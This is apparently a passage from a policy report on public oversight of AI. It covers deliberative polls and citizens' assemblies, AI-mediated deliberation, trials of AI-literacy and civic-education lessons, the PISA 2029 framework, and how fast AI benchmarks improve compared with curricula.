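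| Successful demonstrations | Discussion, plus 15 demonstrations that work | What polished demonstrations add |
| Realistic demonstrations | Discussion, plus the same 15 systems failing as often as they do in ordinary use | Whether seeing failures changes the result |

Before and after, everyone would say how much they would rely on each of ten AI systems, five with low error rates and five with high ones. If members learn, they should become better at telling the two kinds apart. If the successful demonstrations merely win people over, members who see them will trust all ten systems more, including the error-prone ones. Organisers could test the influence of speakers in the same way, by giving randomly chosen groups different experts.

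### What control groups reveal

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run several deliberative polls on AI. These are larger and shorter than assemblies, and participants rate proposals that somebody else has written. In the 2023 Meta forum that DeliberationBench used as a comparison, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered 38 proposals about how chatbots should behave. Another 1,108 people, the control group, completed the surveys but took no part in the event. The researchers calculated its effect as

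(participants' rating after − before) − (control group's rating after − before)

One proposal was that a chatbot designed as an assistant should be able to give answers that some people might find offensive. Average support among American participants fell by about 0.14 points on a 10-point scale, but it fell by 0.58 points among Americans in the control group, who had not attended the discussion. Without a control group, the researchers might have concluded that the discussion had made people slightly less tolerant of offensive answers. The Belgian panel had no control group for this kind of comparison.

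Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, found that the event had statistically significant effects on opinions about 11 proposals in Spain, 8 in Germany, 7 in Brazil and only 4 in the United States. Given the number of proposals tested, chance alone would produce about two per country, so the event changed few American opinions. The clearest American effect was lower support for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user. Chang and colleagues reasonably add that it is useful to know when people keep an opinion after hearing the opposing arguments. The comparison with the control group is imperfect, however, because only 41% of the Americans invited took part, and they may have been more open to changing their minds than people in the control group.

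In November 2025, Meta and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 319 Americans to discuss AI wearables, especially glasses that can record and interpret what their wearer sees. The lab also tested what participants knew (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026).

| Question | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| What frontier AI is | 51% | 79% |
| What AI wearables are | 46% | 60% |
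| What "hallucination" means | 38% | 55% |
| How AI models learn | 40% | 47% |
| What kind of data language models use | 12% | 13% |

Participants learned vocabulary but not much about how AI works. Part of the vocabulary gain may come from seeing the same questions twice. The control group also took both surveys, but the lab didn't publish that group's scores on these questions. More importantly for public oversight, none of the five questions was about who may inspect an AI system or how to challenge its maker, so the results can't show whether people became better able to govern AI.

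Deliberation seems to make people more positive about AI. In each of ten national groups that took part in Meta's forums between 2023 and 2025, the share who thought AI had a positive effect on their lives rose during the event. Members of the Swiss assembly also reported a more favourable view of AI at the end. But Meta sells AI products and EPFL develops AI, so it would be useful to see whether views shifted the same way at an event run by a trade union or a consumer group.

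Meta's involvement may also have affected what people discussed. Participants considered whether users, companies, governments or the AI itself should decide how people use the glasses, but the published proposals don't include penalties for a maker whose product records people illegally. A deliberative poll in October 2025 came closer to the choices legislators face. In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado considered proposals from Colorado's AI law, including the legal responsibilities of developers and of organisations that use AI. The control groups had 273 and 67 people.

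### When the public writes a model's rules

*Let the Public Govern AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, gathered 1,000 members of the public in 2023 to help draft a "constitution" for a model. A constitution here is a list of principles used to rate the model's answers during training.

Saffron Huang and colleagues explained the method in 2024. Participants used Polis, an online tool, to propose principles and vote on other people's. Software then grouped people who tended to vote alike, and the researchers favoured principles with support in every group. They scored each principle by taking the share of each group that agreed with it and multiplying those shares together.

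Suppose one group has 800 people and another has 200. If 90% of the large group and 30% of the small one support a principle, it has 78% support overall but scores only 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27. A principle that 70% of each group supports has less support overall but scores 0.49, so it ranks higher. This scoring protects minorities from being outvoted but tends to remove the most disputed questions, which the company must then settle some other way.

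About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. When the researchers trained a small model on each, the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias and did about as well on language and mathematics. Anthropic later added a principle on respect for disability rights from the exercise to the constitution of its commercial model Claude 3. The public therefore had a small but real influence on a product, and the company decided how much influence to allow.

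The effects of a larger industry forum are harder to trace. In November 2025, 503 people in India and the United States discussed AI agents at a forum involving Meta, Microsoft and four other companies. According to Stanford FSI's *People Shaping AI*, academics and non-profit groups checked the briefing materials for balance. Participants were cautious about letting agents handle medical or financial tasks, but more open to it if users had to approve the final action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists these preferences but does not name any product Meta changed because of them. An executive at Cohere, another of the companies, said the results underscored the importance of the areas it already focused on.

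Claudia Chwalisz, founder of the non-profit DemocracyNext, doubts that such exercises can amount to democratic oversight. In *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*, from the newsletter demnext, she objects that the companies choose the questions, don't have to act on the answers, and sometimes exclude people who know nothing about AI. She still considers the exercises a useful start, which is fair because a company is entitled to ask its users how a product should behave. But it shouldn't present their answers as public consent on matters it didn't ask about.

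### Getting officials to answer

Downs's formula applies to assemblies too. In an assembly of 41, a member's vote breaks a tie about 13% of the time if each of the other 40 members is equally likely to vote either way. But if officials act on only one recommendation in 20, the chance that a member's vote changes policy falls to about 0.6%.

The three open consultations that Aaronson and Moreno compared show how little governments sometimes do with what people tell them.

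| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commented | 74% individuals | 58% academics | 36% individuals, 24% firms |
| Time allowed | Five weeks | Nine days | Nine weeks |
| What officials did | Published a report that didn't show how the comments had influenced it | Published the final plan six days later, with the draft's structure and content largely intact | Published a response that linked public concerns to planned measures |

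The American notice contained 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Australia did better, perhaps partly because its consultation overlapped with the royal commission's report on Robodebt. The Australian government held a virtual town hall with 345 participants and set up a temporary expert group in response to comments. Aaronson and Moreno are a little harsh in calling Australia as unresponsive as the others, since it at least let people see what it had done with their comments.

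California tried to reach more people by opening an online programme on AI to every resident in May 2026. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), participants most strongly supported holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. But because participants weren't chosen by lottery, the programme can't show what Californians in general would want. The state says the recommendations will help guide policy, but that promise is hard to check.

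Ireland has a better record of acting on assemblies' recommendations. In 2017 a citizens' assembly recommended changing the constitution's near-total ban on abortion. A parliamentary committee studied the recommendation, the government called a referendum, and in May 2018 two-thirds of voters approved the change. Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics* reports that an Irish parliamentary committee has since recommended an assembly on AI. In Belgium's small German-speaking region, a permanent citizens' council has chosen topics for assemblies since 2019, and politicians must explain why they reject a recommendation.

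These examples point to a difficulty for more ambitious plans. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a global assembly on the speed of AI development, independent of companies and national governments. Independence would make it harder for either to choose the experts or limit the agenda. But it could also mean that nobody has to answer the assembly, so the organisers would need some governments to commit in advance to replying publicly.

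Planners can start with a decision that a local body has the power to make. A school district, for instance, could choose 30 parents, students and staff by lottery and ask them whether to renew the contract for its AI tutor. Before sending invitations, the school board should publish the question, the budget and the options it is willing to accept. It should also promise to answer each recommendation within 60 days, with reasons for any refusal. A year later, the participants would return to question the board about what it had done.

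### AI mediators and simulated citizens

Assemblies are hard to expand because good discussion takes time and works best in small groups. AI might help by drafting statements that many people can accept. A team led by Google DeepMind built the best-known system of this kind, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

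Each person in a small group first writes a short opinion, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafts perhaps 32 group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and software counts these predicted rankings as votes. The members then rank the most successful statements themselves and criticise the winner, and the system drafts new versions. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

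Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, and the groups were less divided at the end. The system initially gave majority and minority opinions about the right weight, but after people submitted their criticisms, it gave minority views too much. It also optimizes for agreement rather than truth, so a group that shares a mistake about AI could end up with a well-written statement of that mistake.

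Whoever sets up a mediator must decide how to combine people's preferences, and the choice can change the result. Suppose five people rate one statement 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1 out of 10, and all rate another 6. The first has the higher average, 7.4, but a rule that protects the least satisfied person would choose the second. The Habermas Machine uses rankings instead of ratings, but Tessler and colleagues point out that its operators could adjust the counting method to give minorities more weight. Citizens should therefore know the rule before they begin, just as voters know how an election will be counted.

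Some researchers want AI agents to take part on people's behalf. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 Americans helped divide imaginary budgets for AI safety in three ways.

| Method | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The person debates with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| An agent interviews the person, then debates for them | 6.9 |
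| A single AI interviews the person and decides | 6.1 |

People considered the agents nearly as fair as taking part themselves. But none of the three methods involved a discussion with other people, so the experiment can't show whether agents could replace an assembly. Asked to compare the two, participants split evenly.

The researchers also ran thousands of debates in which AI played the citizens as well as their agents. Agents had more influence on the outcome when instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less, and their influence also depended on the model used. In a real system, people who knew how to instruct an agent, or could pay for a better one, might therefore have more say than others. About 80% of the human participants were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

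Simulated citizens also agreed too easily. All 1,000 debates about how to govern large groups of AI agents ended at the earliest possible point because the participants had already agreed. Real citizens seldom agree so quickly. An official who tested a policy on simulated citizens could easily conclude that nobody objected to it.

AI may be more useful for helping people hear one another. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, used an AI interviewer to record people's experiences of issues such as hiring and the minimum wage. In a randomised experiment with 181 people, those who explored other participants' views and listened to recordings of their experiences found the process more legitimate, even though everyone met some decisions they disagreed with. They also understood other people's perspectives better, but weren't consistently more willing to talk to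 them. An organisation could misuse the method by playing moving recordings to make people accept a decision it never intended to change.

Agents that debate on people's behalf pose a further problem for civic education. Participants changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they joined the debate, compared with 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. The difference is small, and changing one's mind isn't proof of learning, but someone who only gives an interview gets no practice at answering objections. A class could use AI to draft a statement from the students' opinions, but the students should do the arguing themselves.

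## Testing whether the education worked

Students who argue well about AI at the end of a course may have argued just as well at the start. To find out whether the course helped, a school has to measure what it wanted students to learn and compare their results with those of similar students who didn't take it. The German trial of lateral reading had such a control group, unlike the MIT study of fake news.

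Researchers have mostly tested AI literacy lessons by watching students use chatbots, and civic education by measuring voter turnout. Neither method directly measures whether people can oversee AI, but someone planning an evaluation can use parts of both.

### What to measure

A course may change what students know, how well they think they are doing, which advice they rely on, and what they do as citizens. Knowledge is the easiest to test. A teacher can ask students in writing who may demand documents from an AI developer, for example. The school should use different questions before and after the course. To measure confidence, the teacher can ask students how many questions they think they got right and compare that with the real number.

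Civic action is evidence that the education worked only if students choose to do it. The letter to a legislator in the six-lesson unit shows that students can write one when a teacher tells them to. Three months after the unit, the school could tell all students, including those who haven't taken it, about a public consultation on AI, and later ask them anonymously whether they sent a comment.

Reliance is the easiest to measure badly. People can accept wrong AI advice (over-reliance) or reject right advice (under-reliance). Suppose researchers show each student 20 chatbot answers, 10 right and 10 wrong.

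| Lesson | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Good decisions out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2 | 13 |
| One that makes students distrust everything | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| One that teaches students to tell right from wrong | 2 | 2 | 16 |

A researcher who counted only the wrong answers that students accepted would rank the lesson in distrust best of the three, although it left students worse off than no lesson. The lesson would do more damage outside the classroom, where chatbots are usually right. If 90 of 100 answers were right, students taught to distrust everything would make 27 good decisions, compared with 77 for students who had no lesson.

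### Four minutes of reading in Estonia

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, measured both mistakes among Estonian students in their last year of school. Ten of the 72 schools they invited took part, and they analysed results from 36 students. They randomly assigned 19 of them to a lesson, which was a text on how ChatGPT works, what goes wrong with it and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its errors. The other 17 read only a short general introduction. The lesson took 4.3 minutes on average and the introduction took 0.9.

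Everyone then attempted eight logic puzzles meant for 7th and 8th graders. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of an answer from GPT-4o, which was right four times and wrong four times. Students decided whether to use that answer, and if they refused it, they chose from four others.

| | Read the lesson | Read the introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected right answers | 36.8% | 19.1% |
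| Mistaken decisions out of 8 | 3.4 | 3.0 |

The difference in accepting wrong answers could easily be due to chance, but the difference in rejecting right ones was statistically significant. On these figures, the lesson made students more suspicious of answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

However, the experiment was too small to show much about over-reliance. Its results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13, so Puppart and Aru go too far in suggesting that even a larger study would probably not find a large effect. They also excluded five students who read the lesson in under 30 seconds, which may have left the more conscientious readers in the lesson group.

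The finding on under-reliance has a weakness too. When a student refused ChatGPT's answer, the researchers removed it from the list of options. A student who refused a correct answer to work the problem out independently could therefore no longer choose it, even after reaching the same result. Some of what the study counts as under-reliance may have been sensible checking.

Even when students rejected a wrong answer, they usually failed to find the right one, succeeding in only 22 of 69 cases. Telling students to slow down would not be enough, because those who took longer to decide tended to reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones. Puppart and Aru recommend that future lessons also cover the tasks on which models are reliable. Current models would seldom fail such puzzles, so a new version of the experiment would need harder ones.

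### Two hours of practice in France

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results from a longer lesson, a two-hour workshop they ran for students aged 13 to 15 at a French middle school. Students learned how language models produce text and why they make mistakes, then worked in small groups. They read a prompt, predicted whether it would get a good answer, tried it, judged the answer and improved the prompt.

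Two days later, these students and a control group each had 90 minutes to solve six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. The problems were on paper, so students couldn't paste them into the chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Three of the six prompts left out information the chatbot needed, but the researchers didn't tell students this.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
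|---|---|---|
| Accepted a vague prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a vague prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score for final answers, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The difference for good prompts could be due to chance, but the other differences were statistically significant. The rise in follow-up questions is the most useful result, because people can also ask follow-up questions when an official or a company gives them a vague answer.

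It is less clear whether students became better at telling good prompts from vague ones. Workshop students accepted somewhat fewer of both than the control group did, and their advantage on the study's measure of this skill could have been due to chance. They may have become more reluctant to use other people's prompts in general, which would explain part of the result. If so, it did them little harm, because students who replaced a good prompt tended to end up with worse answers in the control group but not in the workshop group.

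The study assigned whole classes to the workshop or control group by timetable rather than at random, so the workshop classes may already have been better at science. Of the 162 students who started, 27 attended the workshop but missed the test and 19 didn't finish the problems, leaving 76 in the workshop group and 40 in the control group. If the 27 were less diligent than their classmates, their absence made the workshop look more effective than it was.

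### Why the two lessons had different results

The results may differ because the French students practised for two hours while the Estonians read for four minutes, but the tests also differed. An Estonian student more or less had to solve the puzzle to reject a wrong answer confidently. French students could respond to a poor answer by asking another question, which takes less knowledge. The Estonians couldn't do this because they were given a screenshot. Practice may teach people to question a chatbot but not to catch its mistakes, in which case both results are right.

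Researchers could compare the text and the workshop by randomly assigning classes to one, the other or neither, and giving every class both tests. Until someone does, practice looks like the better choice for a planner, but the French study doesn't show that it reduces over-reliance.

A course on oversight needs a different reliance test, because neither study asked students to judge claims about AI or the companies that make it. A teacher could collect 20 statements from system cards, news reports and campaign groups, ten that hold up against independent documents and ten that don't. Students would have half an hour to look into them and decide which to accept. The teacher would report both how many unsound statements students accepted and how many sound ones they rejected, so that a class that had merely become cynical about AI companies would not score well.

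### When students mark themselves

Schools would learn little about whether a lesson worked by asking students what they had learned. The Estonians who read the lesson felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but they didn't use it any better. In France, Clerc and colleagues gave students a questionnaire about their knowledge and opinions of AI. Their scores had almost no correlation (0.01) with how well they did on the science problems.

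People who know more about AI may even be worse at judging how well they perform with it. In a study published in 2026, Daniela Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people use ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. On average, participants overestimated their scores by about four problems. Those with higher AI literacy were more confident but judged their performance less accurately. A second study with 452 people gave similar results.

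This is a good reason to test whether lessons make people overconfident, but it doesn't show that they do, since the researchers didn't teach anyone. Their measure of AI literacy also relied on people's ratings of their own abilities, and someone who overrates one ability may well overrate others. Suppose a course raises the average score from 12 to 13 out of 20 while students' estimates of their scores rise from 14 to 17. The students have learned something, but they now overrate themselves by four points instead of two, and they might check less as a result.

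### Whether civic education changes what people do

The best-known evidence that a school can change civic behaviour comes from Democracy Prep, a network of American charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. Its students visit legislators, testify at hearings and campaign on election days in T-shirts that read "I Can't Vote, but You Can!" In their final year, they investigate a social problem and carry out a plan to address it.

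The schools admit students by lottery, so chance decides who gets an offer. Brian Gill and colleagues, who published their full study in 2020, followed 1,060 applicants who were old enough to vote in 2016. Turnout was 6 percentage points higher among lottery winners than among losers. But only 44% of winners enrolled, and 19% of losers enrolled anyway, so for every 100 winners, only 25 enrolled because they won. If winning affected turnout only through enrollment, those 25 account for all six extra voters, and attending raised their turnout by 6 ÷ 25, or 24 percentage points.

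That would mean the schools had more than doubled their students' turnout. According to Education Next's *A Life Lesson In Civics*, the researchers had expected such an estimate to be uncertain and had decided beforehand to combine it with earlier research. They collected 29 studies of other educational programmes, which had found an average rise in voting of about 6 points, and assumed that these findings were exaggerated by a factor of two. The combined estimate for Democracy Prep was 12 points, with a 98% probability that the true effect was above zero.

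Chalkbeat's *Can schools encourage students to be more involved citizens* (2018) notes that Democracy Prep commissioned the study, although the researchers were independent. The lottery makes it hard for a sponsor to bias the result. A more serious problem is that the study measured the effect of everything about the schools together, so it can't isolate the effect of civics teaching.

Other schools have raised turnout without specialising in civics. *Why Does Education Increase Voting* (Cohodes and Feigenbaum, 2021) used lotteries at Boston charter schools and found that attending one raised turnout by 6 percentage points, from 35%, in the first presidential election after a student turned 18. It found only weak evidence, from schools whose mission statements emphasised civics, that civic skills were the reason. Turnout rose most among the groups of students whose attendance, behaviour and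 progress through school had improved most. Perhaps students who learn to attend reliably and finish what they start also become more likely to vote.

The Boston effect appeared only in presidential elections. In midterms and primaries, where fewer people vote and each vote counts for more, the schools made no difference. This gives planners less reason to hope that students will later watch how a school board buys AI.

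Requiring students to pass a civics test has done even less. In *The Stubborn Unresponsiveness of Youth Voter Turnout to Civic Education*, Jung and Gopalan used surveys from 1996 to 2020 to compare American states before and after they introduced compulsory civics tests, and found no significant effect on young people's turnout. Penn State's *Civics test policy fails to increase youth voter turnout, researchers find* reports a difference of at most 1.5 percentage points.

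Few other good trials exist. For *Citizenship Education for Political Engagement* (2021), Steven Donbavand and Bryony Hoskins screened 2,620 search results and found only 25 controlled trials, some not randomised. The trials mostly supported participatory teaching, whole-school approaches and teacher training. They also gave reason to doubt that knowledge alone changes behaviour. Most research concerns rich countries, but Education Progress' *Civic education can shape young citizens' political behaviour* cites a randomised trial in Uganda in which civic education encouraged people to act together to demand roads, medicine and food, which is closer to public oversight than voting is.

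The subject matter may also be important. Dym (2026), in *Making Civics Salient*, ran a randomised civics mini-course and a survey experiment with 586 participants, and found that material on local issues increased students' political knowledge and their belief that they could make a difference. In earlier focus groups in Philadelphia, an 18-year-old complained that learning about lobbying in Washington didn't help with the politics his mother faced while raising a family alone. This gives some reason to start an AI course with a service the school itself uses.

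Dym found mixed results for trust in government and suggests that lower trust may be a good sign because it can move people to act. That is sometimes true, but if researchers count both higher and lower trust as success, no change in trust could show that the course had failed. They should say in advance which change they hope for, or measure whether students trust the right institutions for the right things.

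### What PISA will test in 2029

Most governments will get their first international figures on AI literacy from PISA, the OECD's regular survey of what fifteen-year-olds can do. Its next special subject is media and AI literacy. According to The Educator's *World's biggest education test to assess students on AI literacy*, the field trial will be in 2028 and the main survey in 2029.

*Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first draft of what the test will cover. The draft has five competences, and the experts who advised on it recommend spending half the time on two of them.

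| Competence | Share of testing time | An example task |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse and evaluate | 25% | Look across several sources to judge a claim or a photograph |
| Create | 25% | Edit an image or a video to make a new message |
| Reflect and act ethically and responsibly | 50% for these three together | Decide in which situations to use a chatbot |
| Access and use | | Change privacy settings on an account |
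| Participate and collaborate | | Advise relatives on which uses of AI are risky |

Some questions will be multiple choice. In longer tasks, students will work on a simulated computer with its own chat program, browser and AI tools. In the draft's main example, a student plays a journalist whose manager sends a news story and asks whether it is true. The student searches a simulated web, opens pages in separate tabs and checks who wrote them. The student then reports whether the story is accurate, partly accurate or inaccurate, and gives supporting links.

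This is a much better test than a questionnaire because it records what students do. How well it measures judgement depends on the mix of misleading and sound material. In another example task, students judge whether there are good reasons to question online content. If nearly all of the content is misleading, a student who questions everything will get high marks. The test also needs plenty of sound material, and students should lose marks for rejecting it.

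The draft says little about governing AI. It lists citizenship as one of the five purposes for which people use media, and it says that economic and political interests shape how companies develop AI. But none of the 15 example tasks involves a regulator, a law or a way to hold an AI company to account, and the closest topic they cover is managing one's own privacy. A country could rank first even if its students didn't know that anyone can appeal against an automated decision.

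Such questions are awkward for an international test because laws differ between countries, but the test could invent a country and put its rules on the simulated computer's imitation web. A student would receive a letter refusing a family's housing benefit, find out whether software had influenced the decision, work out which office hears appeals and ask it for the right records before the deadline. No student would know the law beforehand. There is still time to add a task like this before the field trial.

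PISA also can't show which lessons work. It tests a sample of students once, so a high score might reflect good teaching, fast computers at home or a strong general education.

### Who agreed to the goal?

Some critics object to having the test at all. Governments care about their PISA rankings, and schools tend to teach what tests measure. If the OECD measures AI literacy before societies have agreed what it is or whether schools should teach it, schools will end up teaching the OECD's version without that agreement, even where parents would rather have more history or less screen time.

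The objection has some merit. Two OECD staff members and six academics wrote the draft, and participating countries commented on it. Few parents or young people commented on the separate framework by the OECD and European Commission, and commenting on how to teach a subject isn't the same as deciding whether to teach it. In Gutmann's view of democratic education, citizens should knowingly shape these choices.

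It is a weaker argument against measuring anything at all. Companies and governments are already putting AI into schools, and without tests nobody would know whether the lessons that come with it work. Judging by the American civics tests, compulsory testing also seems to influence behaviour less than either its supporters or its critics expect. As a sensible compromise, parliaments and school boards could debate the draft before the field trial, with the power to ask for changes or decline to take part. They could start with the draft's lack of questions about who governs AI.

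### How many classes a trial needs

A school that wants to know whether its own course works will need more students than it probably expects. Suppose the course raises test scores by 0.2 standard deviations, which would lift an average student from the middle of the class to ahead of about 58% of it. That would be a worthwhile gain from a few lessons. The number of students needed in each group is

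n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. With d at 0.2, n is 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.04, or 392.

That formula assumes that each student's result is independent of the others'. Students in one class share a teacher, a timetable and one another's jokes, so their scores resemble each other, and a 25th student adds less information than the first. Statisticians measure the resemblance with the intraclass correlation, the share of all variation in scores that lies between classes and not within them. If a trial assigns whole classes to one group or the other, it has to multiply the number of students by

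1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the class size and ρ is the intraclass correlation. For classes of 25 and a correlation of 0.15, this comes to 1 + 24 × 0.15, or 4.6. The trial then needs about 1,800 students in each group, which is 72 classes, or 144 classes in all.

The correlation of 0.15 is an assumption, and a planner should replace it with a figure from similar tests in local schools. Some designs need fewer students.

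| Design | Classes per group | Students per group |
|---|---|---|
| Whole classes of 25 | 72 | 1,800 |
| Ten randomly chosen students from each class | 92 | 920 |
| Whole classes, with an earlier test that predicts half the variation in scores | About 36 | About 900 |

The two school studies are small compared with these numbers. With 36 students, the Estonian experiment could reliably detect only effects of at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is very large for four minutes of reading. The French analysis accounted for the similarity among each student's six answers but not among classmates. On the assumptions used here, its 116 students would provide about as much information as 25 students from 25 different classes, so its results are less certain than they look.

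Trials that measure civic action must be larger still. To detect a rise in turnout from 35% to 38%, researchers would have to follow about 4,000 people in each group for several years, and more if they assigned whole classes rather than individuals to each group. This is one reason to measure smaller actions sooner, such as commenting on a consultation.

Thirty-six schools with four classes each could together run a trial of 144 classes, which no single school could do alone. Each school would draw lots to decide which two classes took the course in the autumn and which two took it in the spring, and would test all four in between. Every class would take the course, and because each school had classes in both groups, differences between schools would not distort the result. The schools would have to agree on the tests before the first lesson and publish the results even if the course made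 no difference.

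## Whether mass education can keep pace with AI

A trial with 144 classes takes at least a year, and developers may replace the models its lessons describe before the results come out. Curriculum writers and teacher trainers have the same problem. Schools can't keep up with everything AI can do, but citizens need little of that knowledge to oversee it, and most of what they need to know changes slowly. It is less clear whether anyone, however well taught, can oversee systems that outperform every expert.

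### Two clocks

The OECD and European Union framework took 13 months to go from draft to final version. Results on FrontierMath, a mathematics test that Epoch AI designed to be hard for AI, show what AI developers achieved over about the same period. In July 2025, Epoch AI added Tier 4 to the test, a set of 50 research-level problems. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them, typically after several weeks of work.

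| Date | Teaching and testing AI literacy | Tier 4 of FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Draft framework published | Not yet released |
| July 2025 | Consultation on the draft | Best model solves about 5% |
| June 2026 | Final framework published | Epoch AI corrects 12 problems and removes 7 |
| September 2026 | Countries begin to use the framework | Best model solves 97.6% |

The first and last scores come from *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, by the QbitAI writer henry (2026). In between, GPT-5 Pro scored 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

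The corrections mean that the early and late scores aren't exactly comparable, but this makes little difference. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gives the best early score as 6.3%, or 3 of the 48 problems that Epoch AI kept private. Even if all 19 faulty problems had counted against the models of 2025, removing them would raise this score only to 3 of 29, or about 10%.

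Schools will not know for years how well students understand AI. Teacher's *PISA 2029* gave September 2026 as the release date for PISA's 2025 results. A similar wait after the 2029 test would put PISA's first AI literacy results in autumn 2030. Another international survey, ICILS, will give 13- and 14-year-olds some AI tasks in 2028, according to the association that runs it (IEA, 2025).

Experts also underestimated how fast AI would improve. As henry recalls, the mathematician Terence Tao thought in 2024 that the hardest problems then in FrontierMath might defeat AI for several years. Epoch AI's own website said that AI might not solve some Tier 4 problems for decades. Fourteen months after the launch of Tier 4, AI had solved every problem left in it at least once. If a curriculum committee had asked leading mathematicians in 2025 what AI couldn't do and printed their answer in a textbook,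 the answer might have been wrong by the time the books reached schools.

One test can't measure everything AI can do. In September, GPT-6 Astra solved only 2 of 68 problems in a newer part of FrontierMath, which asks for complete proofs of questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left open. But a teacher who used that figure to show the limits of AI would have to recheck it every few months.

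### How long a generation takes

Suppose voters are aged 18 to 79, with the same number of people at each of these 62 ages. In autumn 2028, a country starts teaching a course on overseeing AI to everyone aged 11 to 17. By the autumn of a later year T, the share of voters who have taken at least part of the course is

(T − 2028) ÷ 62

| Autumn | Voters who took any of the course | Voters who took all seven years |
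|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 3% | None |
| 2035 | 11% | 2% |
| 2045 | 27% | 18% |
| 2059 | 50% | 40% |

In 2030, two year groups that have taken the course will be old enough to vote, one with a year of it and the other with two. By 2035, there will be seven such groups, with an average of four years each. Young people also tend to vote less. If they vote at two-thirds the rate of everyone else, the 11% of eligible voters who have taken the course by 2035 will cast about 8% of the votes.

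Lowering the voting age to 16, as the British government proposed in 2025, would help a little. The course would then reach about 6% of voters by 2030 and 14% by 2035.

Planners can do more by changing the order of the lessons. If the course builds up to law and regulation over seven years, the first students to vote may leave school before reaching those lessons. A country should therefore teach the six-lesson unit to all its 17-year-olds in the first year, even if they lack the preparation that later students will have. This change won't reach more voters, but those who take the unit will know who may inspect a model.

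Students may also teach their parents. In 2000, Michael McDevitt and Steven Chaffee reported on Kids Voting, a school programme in San Jose, California, that encouraged students to discuss elections at home. Parents paid more attention to politics as a result, especially in poorer families. An AI course could borrow this idea by having students trace a service their family uses.

### National programmes and their teachers

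Governments have made very different choices about how quickly to teach AI and how much to leave to schools.

| Country | Plan | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
| China | National standards for AI literacy, with separate goals for primary, junior high and senior high school | Framework issued in November 2026; AI education at every level by 2030 |
| Estonia | Chatbots and training for students and teachers in upper secondary schools | About 20,000 students and 3,000 teachers from September 2025 |
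| England | Revised national curriculum, with more media literacy and compulsory citizenship lessons in primary schools | First teaching in September 2028 |
| India | AI and computational thinking from Class 3, when children are about eight | From the 2026–27 school year |
| Canada | No national curriculum, because the provinces run the schools | Varies by province |

China's framework has 12 indicators of AI literacy, covering values, knowledge, skills and thinking. According to Xinhua's *China incorporates students' AI literacy into education quality assessment* (2026), an education official warned schools not to turn the indicators into another exam. Schools may find this hard to avoid, because the framework makes AI literacy part of how the state evaluates students and schools. An official quoted in Global Times' *China's Ministry of Education releases AI literacy framework* (2026) stresses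 developing innovative talent and making China a leader in technology, so the framework's purpose also differs from public oversight.

Estonia reaches voters sooner because it started with students aged about 16 and 17, and Estonians can vote in local elections at 16. But the programme is mainly about using AI to learn other subjects. England's slower approach gives schools time to prepare, though the first lessons will come almost three years after the review that recommended the changes. Canada's federal government can pay for digital skills courses but can't require schools to teach them.

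South Korea's experience shows the risk of moving too fast. In March 2025 it introduced digital textbooks that used AI to adapt lessons in mathematics, English and computing. The news site Rest of World reported that developers had 12 months to produce them and reviewers had three months to check them, compared with the usual 18 months and nine months for printed books. Teachers and parents complained about errors, extra work and screen time. That August, the National Assembly removed the books' status as official textbooks, and about half of the schools using them soon stopped. The books taught with AI rather than about it, but a rushed course on AI could fail for the same reasons.

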